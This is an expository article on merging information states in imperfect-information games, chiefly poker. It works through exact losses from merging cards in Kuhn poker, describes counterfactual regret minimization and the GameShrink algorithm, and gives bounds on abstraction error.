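# Information-State Abstraction in Imperfect-Information Games: Which Attributes to Keep and What Is Lost

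## What is an information state, and why merge several into one?

In a game of imperfect information, players must act without seeing everything that has happened. Poker is one example, because each player holds cards the others cannot see. Another is an auction in which only the seller knows what the item is worth. To solve such a game, a computer must work out what to do in every situation that a player can recognise as distinct, and most games that people play have far too many of these. The usual remedy is abstraction, which means treating each group of similar situations as a single situation, solving the smaller game that results, and using the solution in the real one. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from poker, where researchers can count the situations exactly and can often measure how good a strategy is.

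### A three-card game

Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is small enough to describe completely. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) uses it as its main teaching example. Two players each put one chip into the pot and receive one private card from a three-card deck, here a jack, a queen and a king. Player 1 starts, and the players take turns to pass or bet one more chip. A player who passes after a bet gives up the pot. After two passes or two bets in a row, the players show their cards and the higher card wins the pot.

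| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | | higher card wins 1 chip |
| pass | bet | pass | player 2 wins 1 chip |
| pass | bet | bet | higher card wins 2 chips |
| bet | pass | | player 1 wins 1 chip |
| bet | bet | | higher card wins 2 chips |

A game tree is a diagram of everything that can happen in a game. Here it begins with the deal, which has six possible outcomes. Each outcome leads to four positions where a player has to choose: player 1 at the start, player 2 after a pass, player 2 after a bet, and player 1 after a pass and a bet. That makes 24 positions, but the players cannot tell all of them apart. When player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet, player 1 might have the jack or the king. Player 2 cannot tell which, so the two positions make up one information state. All 24 positions pair off in this way, which leaves 12 information states.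 Many authors call the same thing an "information set", meaning the set of positions the player cannot tell apart; "information state" emphasizes what the player knows.

A strategy gives a probability for each legal action at each of a player's information states. It cannot depend on the hidden card, so player 2, holding the queen, must use the same probabilities in both possible positions. Strategies use probabilities because a predictable player is easy to beat. Suppose player 1 passes and player 2 holds the jack, the worst card. Betting would be a bluff, and player 2 must choose how often to do it.

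Suppose player 1 holds the queen and player 2 bets. Player 2 always bets the king here and bets the jack with probability *b*. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king, for an average of (2*b* − 2)/(*b* + 1). The two choices are equal when *b* = 1/3, so player 1 cannot exploit that bluffing rate. If player 2 bluffs less often, player 1 should always fold the queen, and if player 2 bluffs more often, player 1 should always call.

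Reasoning of this sort, carried through all 12 information states, gives a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Kuhn poker is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one player's winnings are the other's losses. In such games, each player's average result is the same in every equilibrium. Game theorists call this result the value of the game, and in Kuhn poker it is a loss of 1/18 of a chip per hand for player 1. In equilibrium, player 2 always bets or calls with the king. With the queen, player 2 passes if player 1 has passed and calls a bet one time in three. With the jack, player 2 bluffs one time in three if player 1 has passed and never calls a bet.

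A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a known opponent. Suppose player 2 follows the equilibrium except that they never bluff with the jack. A bet after a pass then always means the king. Player 1's best response is to fold the queen to that bet and to bet the king at once, since passing can no longer draw a bluff. Player 1 then averages 7/6 of a chip with the king, 0 with the queen, and −1 with the jack, or 1/18 of a chip per hand overall. Against the equilibrium strategy, player 1 would have lost an average of 1/3 of a chip with the queen and done the same with the other two cards. Player 2's change therefore turns their average gain of 1/18 of a chip per hand into an average loss of 1/18.

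That drop of 1/9 of a chip is player 2's exploitability, the amount a strategy loses, relative to equilibrium play, against a best response. Authors differ on whether to average exploitability over the seats. Johanson, Burch and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating State-Space Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games*, do so because players swap seats in most matches. By that convention, a player who makes this mistake in the second seat and plays perfectly in the first has an exploitability of 1/18.

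### Texas hold'em and its size

In two-player Texas hold'em, one player first posts a forced bet called the small blind, and the other posts the big blind, which is twice as large. Each receives two private cards, and a round of betting follows. Three public cards then appear (the flop), then a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with a round of betting after each. A player facing a bet may fold and lose the pot, call by matching the bet, or raise it. If nobody folds, the player with the best five-card hand from their two private cards and the five public cards wins. In the limit version, the rules fix the size of each bet and allow at most four per round. In the no-limit version, a player may bet any whole number of dollars from a minimum up to all the money they have left.

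Poker researchers measure winnings and exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per game, or mbb/g. A player who folds every hand of limit hold'em loses 750 mbb/g, because they give up the small blind half the time and the big blind the other half. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) call a strategy practically perfect if its exploitability is below 1 mbb/g. Even someone who played a best response against such a strategy for 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years could not show with 95% confidence that it was beatable.

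Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counts the information states exactly. In limit hold'em, the number on the river is the number of card combinations times the number of betting situations. By the river a player has seen one of 1,326 private hands, one of 19,600 flops, one of 47 turn cards and one of 46 river cards, which gives about 5.6 × 10¹⁰ combinations. The betting can get through the first round in seven ways and each of the next two in nine, and the last round has ten points at which a player may have to act, so there are 7 × 9 × 9 × 10 = 5,670 betting situations. The product is 3.186 × 10¹⁴, and the earlier rounds add only enough to bring the total to about 3.2 × 10¹⁴. Each information state on the river contains 990 positions, one for each pair of cards the opponent could hold.

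When players remember everything they have done, the number of decision points grows exponentially with the number of moves, because each new move multiplies the histories on which a player can base a choice (Čermák, Lisý and Bošanský, 2018, *Constructing Imperfect Recall Abstractions to Solve Large Extensive-Form Games*).

No-limit hold'em has far more information states. In 2009 the Annual Computer Poker Competition, in which research groups' programs play one another, used a game with blinds of $1 and $2 and $400 for each player, which has about 1.4 × 10⁴⁸ information states. In 2010 the competitors chose to move to blinds of $50 and $100 with $20,000 each. The ratio of money to blinds was the same, so to a human player the game had hardly changed. But players could now choose among up to 20,000 bet sizes, and the number of information states rose to about 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹.

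### Why the number of information states matters

*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, by Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the standard algorithm for approximating an equilibrium in games of this kind. A program repeatedly plays both sides of the game against itself, starting from arbitrary strategies. At each information state, it calculates the regret for every legal action, which is how much more the player would have earned by always taking that action there than by following the current strategy. CFR weights this regret by the probability that chance and the opponent lead play to that information state, as though the player had been trying to reach it (hence "counterfactual"), and adds it to a running total. In the next iteration, the player picks actions in proportion to their totals, counting negative totals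 as zero. If the totals at an information state are 1 for passing and 3 for betting, the player bets three times in four. The strategies can change considerably from one iteration to the next, but their average over all iterations approaches an equilibrium, a point that Neller and Lanctot say people often misunderstand. The proof covers two-player zero-sum games in which players forget nothing. The program stores two numbers for every legal action at every information state, one for the regret and one for the average strategy, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of information states.

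Some merging loses nothing. In limit hold'em, a hand of spades plays just like the same hand in hearts if every other card changes suit to match, and merging such hands reduces the game to 1.38 × 10¹³ information states. Even so, Johanson calculates that ordinary CFR would need 523 terabytes of working memory. For the 2010 no-limit game his figure is about 10¹³⁸ yottabytes, a yottabyte being a trillion terabytes. Bowling and colleagues eventually solved the limit game without any merging beyond the suits, using a variant of CFR and heavy compression. For most of the history of computer poker, though, further merging was the only way to get a strategy for the whole game.

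### Merging, defined

Bitan and Kraus (2017), in *Combining Prediction of Human Decisions with ISMCTS in Imperfect Information Games*, give a formal definition. Write *U*ⁱ for the set of all information states of player *i*. An abstraction is a collection of functions, one per player,

*f*ⁱ : *U*ⁱ → *Ũ*ⁱ, where |*U*ⁱ| ≫ |*Ũ*ⁱ|.

Each function *f* maps every information state of the real game to a member of a much smaller set. Information states that map to the same member form a bucket, and they must have the same legal actions so that a player can act the same way in all of them. A strategy *s* for the small game gives one set of action probabilities per bucket. In the real game, the player uses *s*(*f*(*u*)) at information state *u*. If *f*(*u*) = *f*(*v*), the player uses the same probabilities at *u* and *v*, even if the hands differ.

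Kuhn poker is a small example. Let *f* keep the betting as it is but replace the jack and the queen with a single label, "low", and the king with "high". The 12 information states become 8. The bucket "low card, facing an opening bet" contains both the jack and the queen. In equilibrium, player 2 never calls that bet with the jack and calls it one time in three with the queen, but any strategy for the 8-state game must call equally often with both.

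Merging information states leaves the real game unchanged but shrinks the set of strategies the player can use. *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games* (Sandholm, 2015) describes abstraction in general as a restriction on the players' strategies, and divides the procedure into three stages. First, an abstraction algorithm (or, in the early days, a person) builds a smaller game. Then a solver such as CFR finds an approximate equilibrium of that game. Finally, the player carries the resulting strategy back to the original game.

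The first poker program built with CFR went through these stages. Zinkevich and colleagues sorted the starting hands into ten buckets of equal size, using a measure of how likely each hand was to win. They divided each bucket into ten again after the flop, the turn and the river, so a player's cards on the river were represented by one of 10,000 sequences of bucket numbers. They did not merge any betting sequences. Multiplying the buckets by the betting situations in each round gives 5.73 × 10⁷ information states instead of 3.19 × 10¹⁴, a reduction by a factor of more than five million. They then ran two billion iterations of CFR in under fourteen days on four processors. To play a hand, the program finds the bucket its cards belong to, looks up the probabilities stored for that bucket and the betting so far, and picks an action at random according to those probabilities.

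Within the small game, the resulting strategy was close to perfect, as a best response could win only about 2 mbb/g from it. But that figure applies only to an opponent who sees the same ten buckets per round and has to play every hand in a bucket the same way. Real opponents can distinguish their hands as finely as they like, and Zinkevich and colleagues note that a strategy from outside the abstraction might win far more.

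Size is the main reason for abstracting a game, though Sandholm lists others. Some solvers accept only games with a finite number of actions, and some games are too complicated to write down in full. He remarks that any game model of a real auction or negotiation is already an abstraction.

### Merging information states and restricting actions

Another way to shrink a game is to remove actions, which is called action abstraction. A program for no-limit hold'em might consider only four choices, for example fold, call, bet the size of the pot, and bet everything. This also reduces the number of information states, because there are fewer betting histories to tell apart. Merging information states differs in that it makes a player act the same way in different situations.

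Large games often require merging actions as well as information states. The no-limit poker game of 2010 has about 10¹⁵¹ betting sequences even without counting the different cards players might hold, so a program that put every hand into a single bucket still could not store a strategy for it. Bitan and Kraus faced a similar problem in Cheat, a bluffing game in which players get rid of cards by laying them face down and announcing a rank, truthfully or not. A player with eight cards has 164 possible moves, most of them different choices of which one to four cards to lay down. Bitan and Kraus reduced these to 18 by describing a claim only by whether the announced rank goes up or down, whether the claim is true, and how many cards it covers.

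A player who has merged information states always knows which bucket applies during play, because *f* covers every information state in the real game. But a player who has removed actions may meet an opponent who uses one of them, such as a bet of $137 when the small game included only $100 and $200, and then needs an extra rule to translate it. Sandholm regards this translation as a serious weakness of no-limit programs, which an opponent can exploit by choosing awkward bet sizes. The rest of this discussion concerns merging information states.

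### The trade-off

Smaller games take less computation to solve. Zinkevich and colleagues repeated their experiment with fewer buckets per round. With eight, the small game had 276 billion positions and took 261 hours to solve; with five, it had 6.45 billion positions and took 33 hours. But with five buckets of equal size, a player has to bet the same way in the first round with every hand in a bucket, which holds a fifth of all starting hands, or about 265.

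Bitan and Kraus describe this as an inherent trade-off, in which fewer buckets make it more likely that information states calling for different play end up in the same one. This is only a tendency. Some merging loses nothing, as the suits in hold'em show, and a finer abstraction can occasionally produce a worse strategy than a coarser one. Johanson and colleagues say that success depends on both the size of the abstract game and which features of a situation determine its bucket. Two abstractions with ten buckets each can differ greatly in quality, depending on which hands they put together.

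## What does a player lose when two information states are merged?

A player loses value whenever two merged information states have different best actions. Suppose a player is equally likely to be in state A, where calling pays 2, or in state B, where calling loses 1. Folding pays 0 in either state. A player who can tell the states apart calls in A and folds in B, which earns 1 on average. A player who has merged them must call equally often in both. Each call then earns (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 on average, so the best that player can do is call every time. Merging therefore loses the player 0.5 on average, all of it from the calls in B.

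If calling paid 1 in state B instead, the player would want to call in both states, and merging would cost nothing. In general, write *p*(*s*) for the probability of state *s* and *r*(*s*, *a*) for the payoff of action *a* there. Merging the states costs

Σ *p*(*s*) max *r*(*s*, *a*) − max Σ *p*(*s*) *r*(*s*, *a*),

where each maximum is over actions and each sum is over states. In the first term the player picks an action after learning the state, and in the second term before. The difference is zero exactly when some single action is best in every state. Similar payoffs do not guarantee this. If calling pays 10 in A and 1 in B, the payoffs are far apart and merging is free. If it pays 1 in A and −1 in B, they are much closer together, but merging wipes out everything the player could have earned.

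### Fewer strategies against the same opponent

In a game there is also an opponent, who can change their play in response. In a two-player zero-sum game, the most that player 1 can guarantee on average is

max min *u*₁(*σ*₁, *σ*₂),

where *u*₁ is player 1's average winnings, the maximum is over player 1's strategies *σ*₁, and the minimum is over player 2's strategies *σ*₂. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, prove that if player 1 alone merges states, this guarantee can fall or stay the same but never rise, because the maximum covers fewer strategies while the minimum stays as it was. The proof needs an opponent who still has the full game, and the result can fail when the abstraction limits both players, which is a subject for later.

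In zero-sum games, a player benefits when their own information improves or the opponent's gets worse, but in other games better information can leave a player worse off (Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault, 2021). Their paper, *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures*, measures how much a change in information could matter when the payoffs are unknown. The measure is the largest difference the change makes to the value of any zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1. For a player who cannot distinguish two equally likely states, the largest difference is 1. It occurs in a game where the player guesses the state, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong, because a player who knows the state always wins 1 and one who does not averages 0. In another game with the same two states, the difference may be 0, so the loss from a merge depends on the payoffs as well as the states.

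### Merging the jack and the queen

Kuhn poker is small enough that we can calculate the exact loss from merging two information states. Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* shows that player 1 has infinitely many equilibrium strategies. In the simplest, player 1 always passes at first. If player 2 then bets, player 1 folds the jack, calls one time in three with the queen, and always calls with the king. This strategy achieves the game's value of −1/18 for player 1.

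Now suppose player 1 cannot tell the jack from the queen, either at the start or when facing a bet. Player 1 then has four information states instead of six. Player 2 merges no information states, knows player 1's strategy, and plays a best response to it without seeing player 1's card.

Player 1's best strategy is still to pass first, then call every time with the king and one time in three with the jack or the queen. The table gives player 1's average result in chips for each deal under this strategy, the equilibrium strategy, and the best strategy when the queen and the king are merged instead. In every column, player 2 bets the king after a pass and passes with the other cards.

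| Player 1's card | Player 2's card | Nothing merged | Jack and queen merged | Queen and king merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jack | queen | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| jack | king | −1 | −4/3 | −1 |
| queen | jack | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| queen | king | −4/3 | −4/3 | −5/3 |
| king | jack | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| king | queen | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| average | | −1/18 | −1/9 | −1/9 |

Player 2 cannot do better than this against the jack-queen merge. If player 2 bluffs with the jack, player 1's average result with the queen drops from +1 to 0, because player 1 folds two times in three and wins 2 chips otherwise. But player 1's result with the king rises from +1 to +2, and the two changes cancel. Betting the queen is worse for player 2 than passing, because it gains 1/3 of a chip on average when player 1 has the jack and loses an extra chip when player 1 has the king.

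Only one deal differs from the "nothing merged" column. When player 1 has the jack and player 2 has the king, player 1 now calls one time in three, and loses 2 chips instead of 1 when it does. This deal comes up one time in six, so player 1 loses an extra 1/6 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, which lowers its expected value from −1/18 to −1/9.

Player 1 could avoid those calls by folding both cards, but player 2 could then bluff. Let *c* be the probability that player 1 calls with a jack or queen. If *c* is below 1/3, player 2 should bluff with every jack, and player 1 loses (1 − *c*)/6 per hand. If *c* is above 1/3, player 2 should never bluff, and player 1 loses *c*/3 per hand by calling too often when player 2 bets a king. Player 1 loses least at *c* = 1/3, where both formulas give 1/9.

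Player 1 cannot gain by betting first. Suppose player 2 always bets and calls with the king. With the queen, player 2 never bets and calls an opening bet half the time. With the jack, player 2 bluffs two times in three after a pass and folds to a bet. Against this strategy, player 1 averages −5/6 with a jack or queen by passing, whether they then call or fold, and −7/8 by betting. With the king, passing and then calling averages 4/3, and betting averages 5/4. Player 1 has a jack or queen two times in three, so no merged strategy can average more than 2/3 × (−5/6) + 1/3 × 4/3 = −1/9 against player 2's strategy.

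### Merging the queen and the king

Suppose instead that player 1 recognises the jack but cannot tell the queen from the king. One of the best strategies is to pass first, fold the jack to a bet, and call two times in three with the queen or the king. It also loses 1/9 of a chip per hand.

Again player 2 has no better reply. If player 2 bluffs with the jack, player 1 wins 2 chips two times in three and loses 1 chip one time in three, which averages +1, the same as if both had passed. If player 2 bets the queen, player 1 loses 1 chip with the jack and averages +1 with the king, just as before. The only deal in the table that changes is player 1's queen against player 2's king, where player 1 now calls two times in three instead of one time in three. The extra calls cost 1/6 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/18 of a chip per hand.

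Player 1 can do no better than this against the following strategy. Player 2 always bets and calls with the king, bluffs one time in six with the jack, folds the jack to a bet, never bets the queen, and calls an opening bet with the queen one time in three. Player 1 then averages at most −1 with the jack. Averaged over the queen and king, player 1 gets 1/3 by betting, by passing and folding, or by passing and calling. The best possible average is therefore 1/3 × (−1) + 2/3 × 1/3 = −1/9.

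In the unmerged game, player 1 always calls with the king and calls with the queen one time in three. When player 2 bluffs with the jack, player 1 holds one of those two cards and so calls two bluffs in three on average. Both merged strategies keep that overall rate, which makes bluffing unprofitable, but player 1 loses control over which cards make the calls. After the first merge, player 1 can no longer fold the jack and still call with the queen. After the second, player 1 can no longer always call with the king and still sometimes fold the queen. In both cases, player 2 wins an extra chip with the king more often.

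### The opponent's response

Player 2 has to change strategy to gain anything from either merge. Suppose player 2 keeps to the equilibrium of the full game and bluffs with the jack one time in three. If player 1 has merged the jack and the queen, player 1 can fold both to every bet and still lose only 1/18 per hand, because at that bluffing rate folding the queen loses no more on average than calling with it. If player 1 has merged the queen and the king, player 1 can likewise call with both every time and lose only 1/18 per hand.

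An opponent who knows about the merge will not keep to that rate. If player 1 folds every jack and queen, player 2 bluffs with every jack, and player 1's loss rises to 1/6 of a chip per hand. If player 1 calls with every queen and king, player 2 stops bluffing, and the loss is again 1/6. With the best merged strategies, player 1 accepts a certain loss of 1/9 to avoid these larger ones.

The bluffing rates in the two checks above, 2/3 and 1/6, come from the same balance that gave 1/3 for the queen alone. The queen faces player 2's king in one deal and a possible bluff in another. The jack-queen bucket faces the king in two deals and a possible bluff in one, so the rate doubles to 2/3. The queen-king bucket faces the king in one deal and a possible bluff in two, so the rate halves to 1/6.

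For this reason, *Abstraction Agent* (Li and Huang, 2026) evaluates a merged strategy against an exact best response from an opponent who distinguishes every hand. Player 1's exploitability under this test is 1/18 of a chip after either merge, or 1/36 averaged over both seats if the same player plays the second seat perfectly.

### Why closeness in rank is a poor guide

Merging cards of neighbouring rank is a natural choice, and it has some merit in Kuhn poker. If the jack and the king are merged, player 1 loses 1/6 of a chip, three times as much as from merging either neighbouring pair, because player 1 must then call with the jack every time in order to call with the king. The losses from the two neighbouring pairs are equal only because of the particular stakes.

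Kuhn also solved the game for other bet sizes. When the bet is twice the ante, the value is 0, and player 1's equilibrium strategy is to pass first, call with the king and fold everything else. Calling with only the king is now enough to deter bluffs, since a bluff puts 2 chips at risk. Player 1 plays the jack and the queen the same way, so merging them loses nothing. If the queen and the king are merged instead, player 1's best strategy is to call half the time with both, and the extra calls with the queen against the king lose 1/6 × 1/2 × 2 = 1/6 of a chip per hand. With the same cards and ranking, the larger bet has eliminated the loss from merging one neighbouring pair and tripled the loss from merging the other.

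Waugh and colleagues found a similar imbalance in Leduc hold'em, a game with two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card, and after a round of betting one public card appears, followed by a second round. A pair with the public card beats everything else, and otherwise the higher card wins. They merged player 1's cards, left player 2 with the full game, and measured player 1's exploitability in thousandths of a bet (two chips) per hand. All their merged versions reduced the public card to whether it paired the player's own. With the three private ranks kept apart, exploitability was 55.2. Merging the jack and the queen raised it to 69.0, while merging the queen and the king instead raised it to 126.3, an increase about five times as large. Merging all three ranks gave 219.3.

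In larger games, too, players often play their strongest and weakest hands the same way and the middle ones differently. In the model in *Limit Continuous Poker* (2026), a hand is a number between 0 and 1, and one player decides whether to bet. In equilibrium, that player bets with the strongest hands, bluffs with the weakest, and checks with the rest. Ranked by strength, the bluffing hands are next to checking hands and farthest from the strong hands that also bet.

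Two hands with the same chance of winning can still call for different play. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015), an account of a match between a poker program and human players, describes a case in which the program's worst bucket held both the three and two of clubs and the three of spades and two of clubs. Either hand can win only by bluffing, though it may occasionally tie. But holding the three of spades rules out some of the opponent's strongest spade flushes. A very large bluff is therefore more likely to succeed with that hand, but the program had to bluff equally often with both because it had merged them. Hands with the same average strength can also have different prospects as more cards appear, and poker researchers have tried to capture this difference with more detailed attributes.

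## When is merging free, and when can its cost be bounded?

When the bet in Kuhn poker is twice the ante, player 1 can merge the jack and the queen without loss, but we know this only because Kuhn had already solved the game. Someone who merges information states to solve a game has to judge the merge beforehand, from the rules. For some merges a theorem guarantees that nothing is lost, and for others a formula bounds the loss.

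### Interchangeable suits

Relabelling the suits of all the cards changes nothing in hold'em, so before any public card appears, a player's two cards matter only through their ranks and whether their suits match. The 1,326 starting hands therefore reduce to 169 kinds: 13 pairs, 78 combinations of different ranks in the same suit (suited), and 78 in different suits (unsuited). Each pair stands for 6 hands, each suited combination for 4 and each unsuited one for 12, so the smaller game must deal them in those proportions.

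After the flop, a player with two spades needs to know how many spades are on the table, but the game would be the same if spades and clubs were swapped throughout the deck. There are 24 ways to relabel the four suits. Treating deals that differ only by relabelling as one reduces the 25,989,600 combinations of private cards and flop to 1,286,792. Poker researchers call this suit isomorphism because the merged deals have exactly the same structure. Programs that merge far more hands often start with this step. Gilpin, Sandholm and Sørensen (2007) used it in *Potential-aware automated abstraction of sequential games* to index hold'em hands, so that a table needs only one entry for each group of equivalent hands.

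### Games with ordered signals

Gilpin and Sandholm (2007), in *Lossless abstraction of imperfect information games*, turned this idea into a theorem and an algorithm that finds such merges without any built-in rule about suits. The theorem covers what they call games with ordered signals, where a signal is anything that chance reveals, such as a card. In each round of these games, chance reveals a fixed number of signals publicly and a fixed number privately to each player, and then the players act. Everyone sees every action. The signals do not depend on what the players do, and the legal actions do not depend on the signals. Payoffs depend on the actions and on how the players' signals rank against one another, and for any given actions, a player with better signals never earns less.

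Poker meets these conditions. The bluffing game Cheat does not, because the face-down cards hide part of each action.

In such a game, two hands are isomorphic if every way the deal could continue from one has an equally likely counterpart from the other, with the same payoffs for every sequence of actions. The theorem is that if players merge isomorphic hands, any Nash equilibrium of the smaller game gives an equilibrium of the original when each player uses the merged hand's strategy for every hand it replaced. It holds for any number of players.

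Suppose the opponents play the smaller game's strategy, which treats isomorphic hands alike. Replacing a player's hand with an isomorphic one then changes neither how the opponents play nor what the player earns from each action. The same actions are therefore best with both hands, and the player gains nothing by telling them apart. The original game may also have equilibria in which players treat the two hands differently, and the smaller game omits those.

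### GameShrink

Gilpin and Sandholm's four-step algorithm, GameShrink, works on the signal tree, which shows everything chance can reveal but leaves out the players' actions.

1. Build the signal tree with nothing merged.
2. Compare complete deals. Two of them match if they give the same payoffs for every sequence of actions.
3. Work backwards to incomplete deals. Two of them match if the deals that can follow one pair off with the deals that can follow the other, so that the members of each pair match. Computer scientists call this a perfect matching, and fast algorithms exist for finding one.
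4. Go through the rounds from first to last, merging deals that match and differ only in the latest signal.

Gilpin and Sandholm illustrate this with a deck of two jacks and two kings, from which each of two players gets one card. The signal tree has 17 nodes: the start, four possible cards for player 1, and three possible cards for player 2 after each of those. If player 1 has a jack, player 2 may have the other jack, which ties, or either king, which wins. This is true of both jacks, so they can be merged. A king wins against either jack and ties with the other king, so the two kings can be merged with each other but not with the jacks. After all possible merges, the tree has seven nodes, and a player with a jack faces the other jack one time in three and a king two times in three.

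In Kuhn poker, GameShrink merges nothing. The jack loses to both other cards, while the queen beats the jack, so GameShrink does not treat the two as equivalent at any bet size. Yet when the bet is twice the ante, player 1 loses nothing by merging them. GameShrink's test compares payoffs under all possible actions, including ones no sensible player would take, so it misses merges that are lossless only under equilibrium play.

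According to Gilpin and Sandholm, GameShrink's running time grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes in the signal tree. That tree is usually far smaller than the game tree because it omits all the betting.

### Rhode Island hold'em

Rhode Island hold'em is a simplified poker game that researchers devised as a test for AI. Each player antes and gets one private card from a full deck. Two public cards follow, one at a time. There is a round of betting after each deal, with at most three bets per round. The best three-card hand wins. The game tree has 3.1 billion nodes, whereas the signal tree has 6,632,705. Exact methods had previously solved poker games with up to about 140,000 nodes.

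An equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game can be found by solving a linear program. For Rhode Island hold'em, that program has 91,224,226 rows and the same number of columns. GameShrink reduced it to 1,237,238 of each in under a second, and a commercial solver then took nearly eight days to find an equilibrium.

The reduction is by a factor of about 74. Suit isomorphism alone cannot achieve this, because it merges at most 24 deals into one. Other merges are possible too. Suppose a player has a heart, the first public card is a spade, and the next is either the nine of hearts or the nine of diamonds. No relabelling of suits turns one case into the other, because only the nine of hearts matches the suit of the player's card. But a flush requires three cards of one suit, and the public cards are of two suits, so nobody can make one. The two nines are therefore strategically equivalent.

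### Why exact merging is not enough

In limit Texas hold'em, suit isomorphism reduces the number of information states by a factor of only about 23, close to the maximum of 24. Even a reduction by a factor of 74, as in Rhode Island hold'em, would leave about 4 trillion. The no-limit game is so large that dividing its size by 24 or 74 makes no practical difference.

Differences in rank are the main obstacle to merging hands without loss. An ace and a king is nearly the same starting hand as an ace and a queen, but some opposing hands beat one and lose to the other, so an exact test keeps them apart. Many hold'em hands are nearly alike, but few are exactly alike, so researchers had to merge hands that differ to shrink the game further. The question is then how much this can lose.

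### Limits on the cost

*Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds* (Christian Kroer and Tuomas Sandholm, 2014) gives a guarantee for a broad class of abstractions in games where players remember everything they have seen and done. *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2016) uses similar reasoning to extend the guarantee to players who forget, which raises further problems, discussed later.

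Take two information states, *I* and *J*, in the same bucket. Pair each way the game can end from *I* with a way it can end from *J*, so that the players take the same actions on both routes. The payoff error of a pair of endings *z* and *z′* is the difference in what the player earns,

|*u*(*z*) − *u*(*z′*)|.

The probability error measures how much chance probabilities differ between the two states. It has two parts: the difference between the probabilities of chance leading from the current position to *z* and to *z′*, and the difference in how likely the player is to be in each position to begin with, such as facing an opponent with a king. Multiplying these differences by the largest payoff in that part of the game converts them into chips.

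Now suppose that players use an equilibrium of the small game in the full one. Kroer and Sandholm prove that the most a player could gain at *I* by switching to a different action is

2 Σ *P*(*s* | *I*) [*R*(*s*) + *C*(*s*)] + *D*.

The sum is over the positions *s* the player might be in, each with probability *P*(*s* | *I*). *R*(*s*) is the payoff error from *s* onward, averaged over later chance events and maximized over actions. *C*(*s*) is the error from later chance events, and *D* is the error in the probabilities of the positions themselves. If the bucket holds more than two states, the formula uses the partner of *I* that gives the largest result.

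The proof starts from an equilibrium of the small game, where no action does better than the player's strategy on average across the bucket. For any given action, the bucket must therefore contain at least one state *J* where switching to that action gains nothing. At *I*, the action can earn at most *R* + *C* more than it does at *J*, and the player's existing strategy can earn at most *R* + *C* less. Switching can therefore look better by up to twice that amount, which is where the 2 comes from. *D* accounts for the different odds of each position.

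We can bound a player's gain over a whole hand by working back from the player's last decision and adding these amounts, each weighted by the probability that chance and the opponents lead play there. If no player can gain more than *ε*, the strategies form an *ε*-equilibrium of the full game. When players have perfect recall, the 2014 result gives a tighter bound because the payoff error counts only once, however many decisions a player makes.

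These limits are much smaller than an earlier one that Marc Lanctot and colleagues proved in 2012, because they average over chance instead of using the largest payoff error under the two states. Kroer and Sandholm compare pairs of aces, kings and twos in poker. Swapping aces for kings changes the winner against some opposing hand, and so does swapping aces for twos, so the largest error is the same for both. On average, though, aces are much closer to kings than to twos.

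### A worked case

Suppose both players in ordinary Kuhn poker merge the jack and the queen into a single "low" card. The theorem does not apply if only player 1 merges them, as in the previous section, because it compares the deal where player 1 has the jack and player 2 has the queen with the reverse deal. That comparison requires player 2 to play both cards the same way, which is certain only if player 2 has merged them too.

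In the small game, two low cards tie on average, since each player is equally likely to have the queen. In one equilibrium, player 1 always passes first, player 2 bets only with the king, and both call only with the king. Bluffing with a low card then does as well as passing. Half the time the opponent has a low card and folds, so the bluff wins 1 chip instead of tying on average. The other half, the opponent has the king and calls, so the bluff loses 2 chips instead of 1.

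In the full game, a player can do better by bluffing with the jack alone. Against the queen, the player wins 1 chip instead of losing 1, and against the king, the player loses an extra chip, as before. The average gain is half a chip with the jack, or 1/6 of a chip per hand, which is the most either player can gain.

Every deal is equally likely, so there is no probability error. The only payoff error arises when one player has the jack and the other has the queen. If one bets and the other calls, the player with the jack loses 2 chips and the player with the queen wins 2, a difference of 4. A player with either card faces the other half the time, so the average error is 2 and the formula gives 4. The player has a jack or a queen two times in three, so the bound for the whole hand is 8/3. Player 1's second decision adds nothing, because in this equilibrium Player 2 bets after a pass only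 with the king.

Neither player can therefore gain more than 8/3 chips, but this bound is useless because no one can lose more than 2 chips in a hand.

If the queen instead wins only a tenth of the usual amount when it meets the jack at a showdown, the small game and its equilibrium stay the same, because two low cards still tie on average. The bound falls to 8/30, or about 0.27 of a chip, and the real gain from bluffing with the jack falls to 1/60, or about 0.017. The bound is sixteen times the true cost in both versions, but in the second it is low enough to rule out a large loss.

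### Choosing the best merge

The formula bounds the loss from each merge, so we can look for the abstraction of a given size with the smallest bound. Consider the information states at a single level of the game tree, and suppose that any grouping of them would meet the theorem's conditions. Define the distance between two states as the amount that merging them adds to the bound. Kroer and Sandholm show that finding the best abstraction is then a clustering problem, in which points are sorted into a fixed number of groups so that each group is compact.

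The right measure of a group's compactness depends on how play reaches the states. If only the players' actions determine which state is reached, a player can steer towards the worst group, so the aim is to make the largest distance within any group as small as possible. Teofilo Gonzalez gave a method for this in 1985. It picks any point, then repeatedly picks the point farthest from its nearest chosen point until there is one for each group, and assigns every other point to the nearest chosen one. The largest distance within a group is then at most twice the smallest possible. If chance alone determines which state is reached, the aim is instead to minimize the sum, over all states, of each state's probability times its distance to the farthest member of its group. Kroer and Sandholm knew of no earlier work on clustering with that objective.

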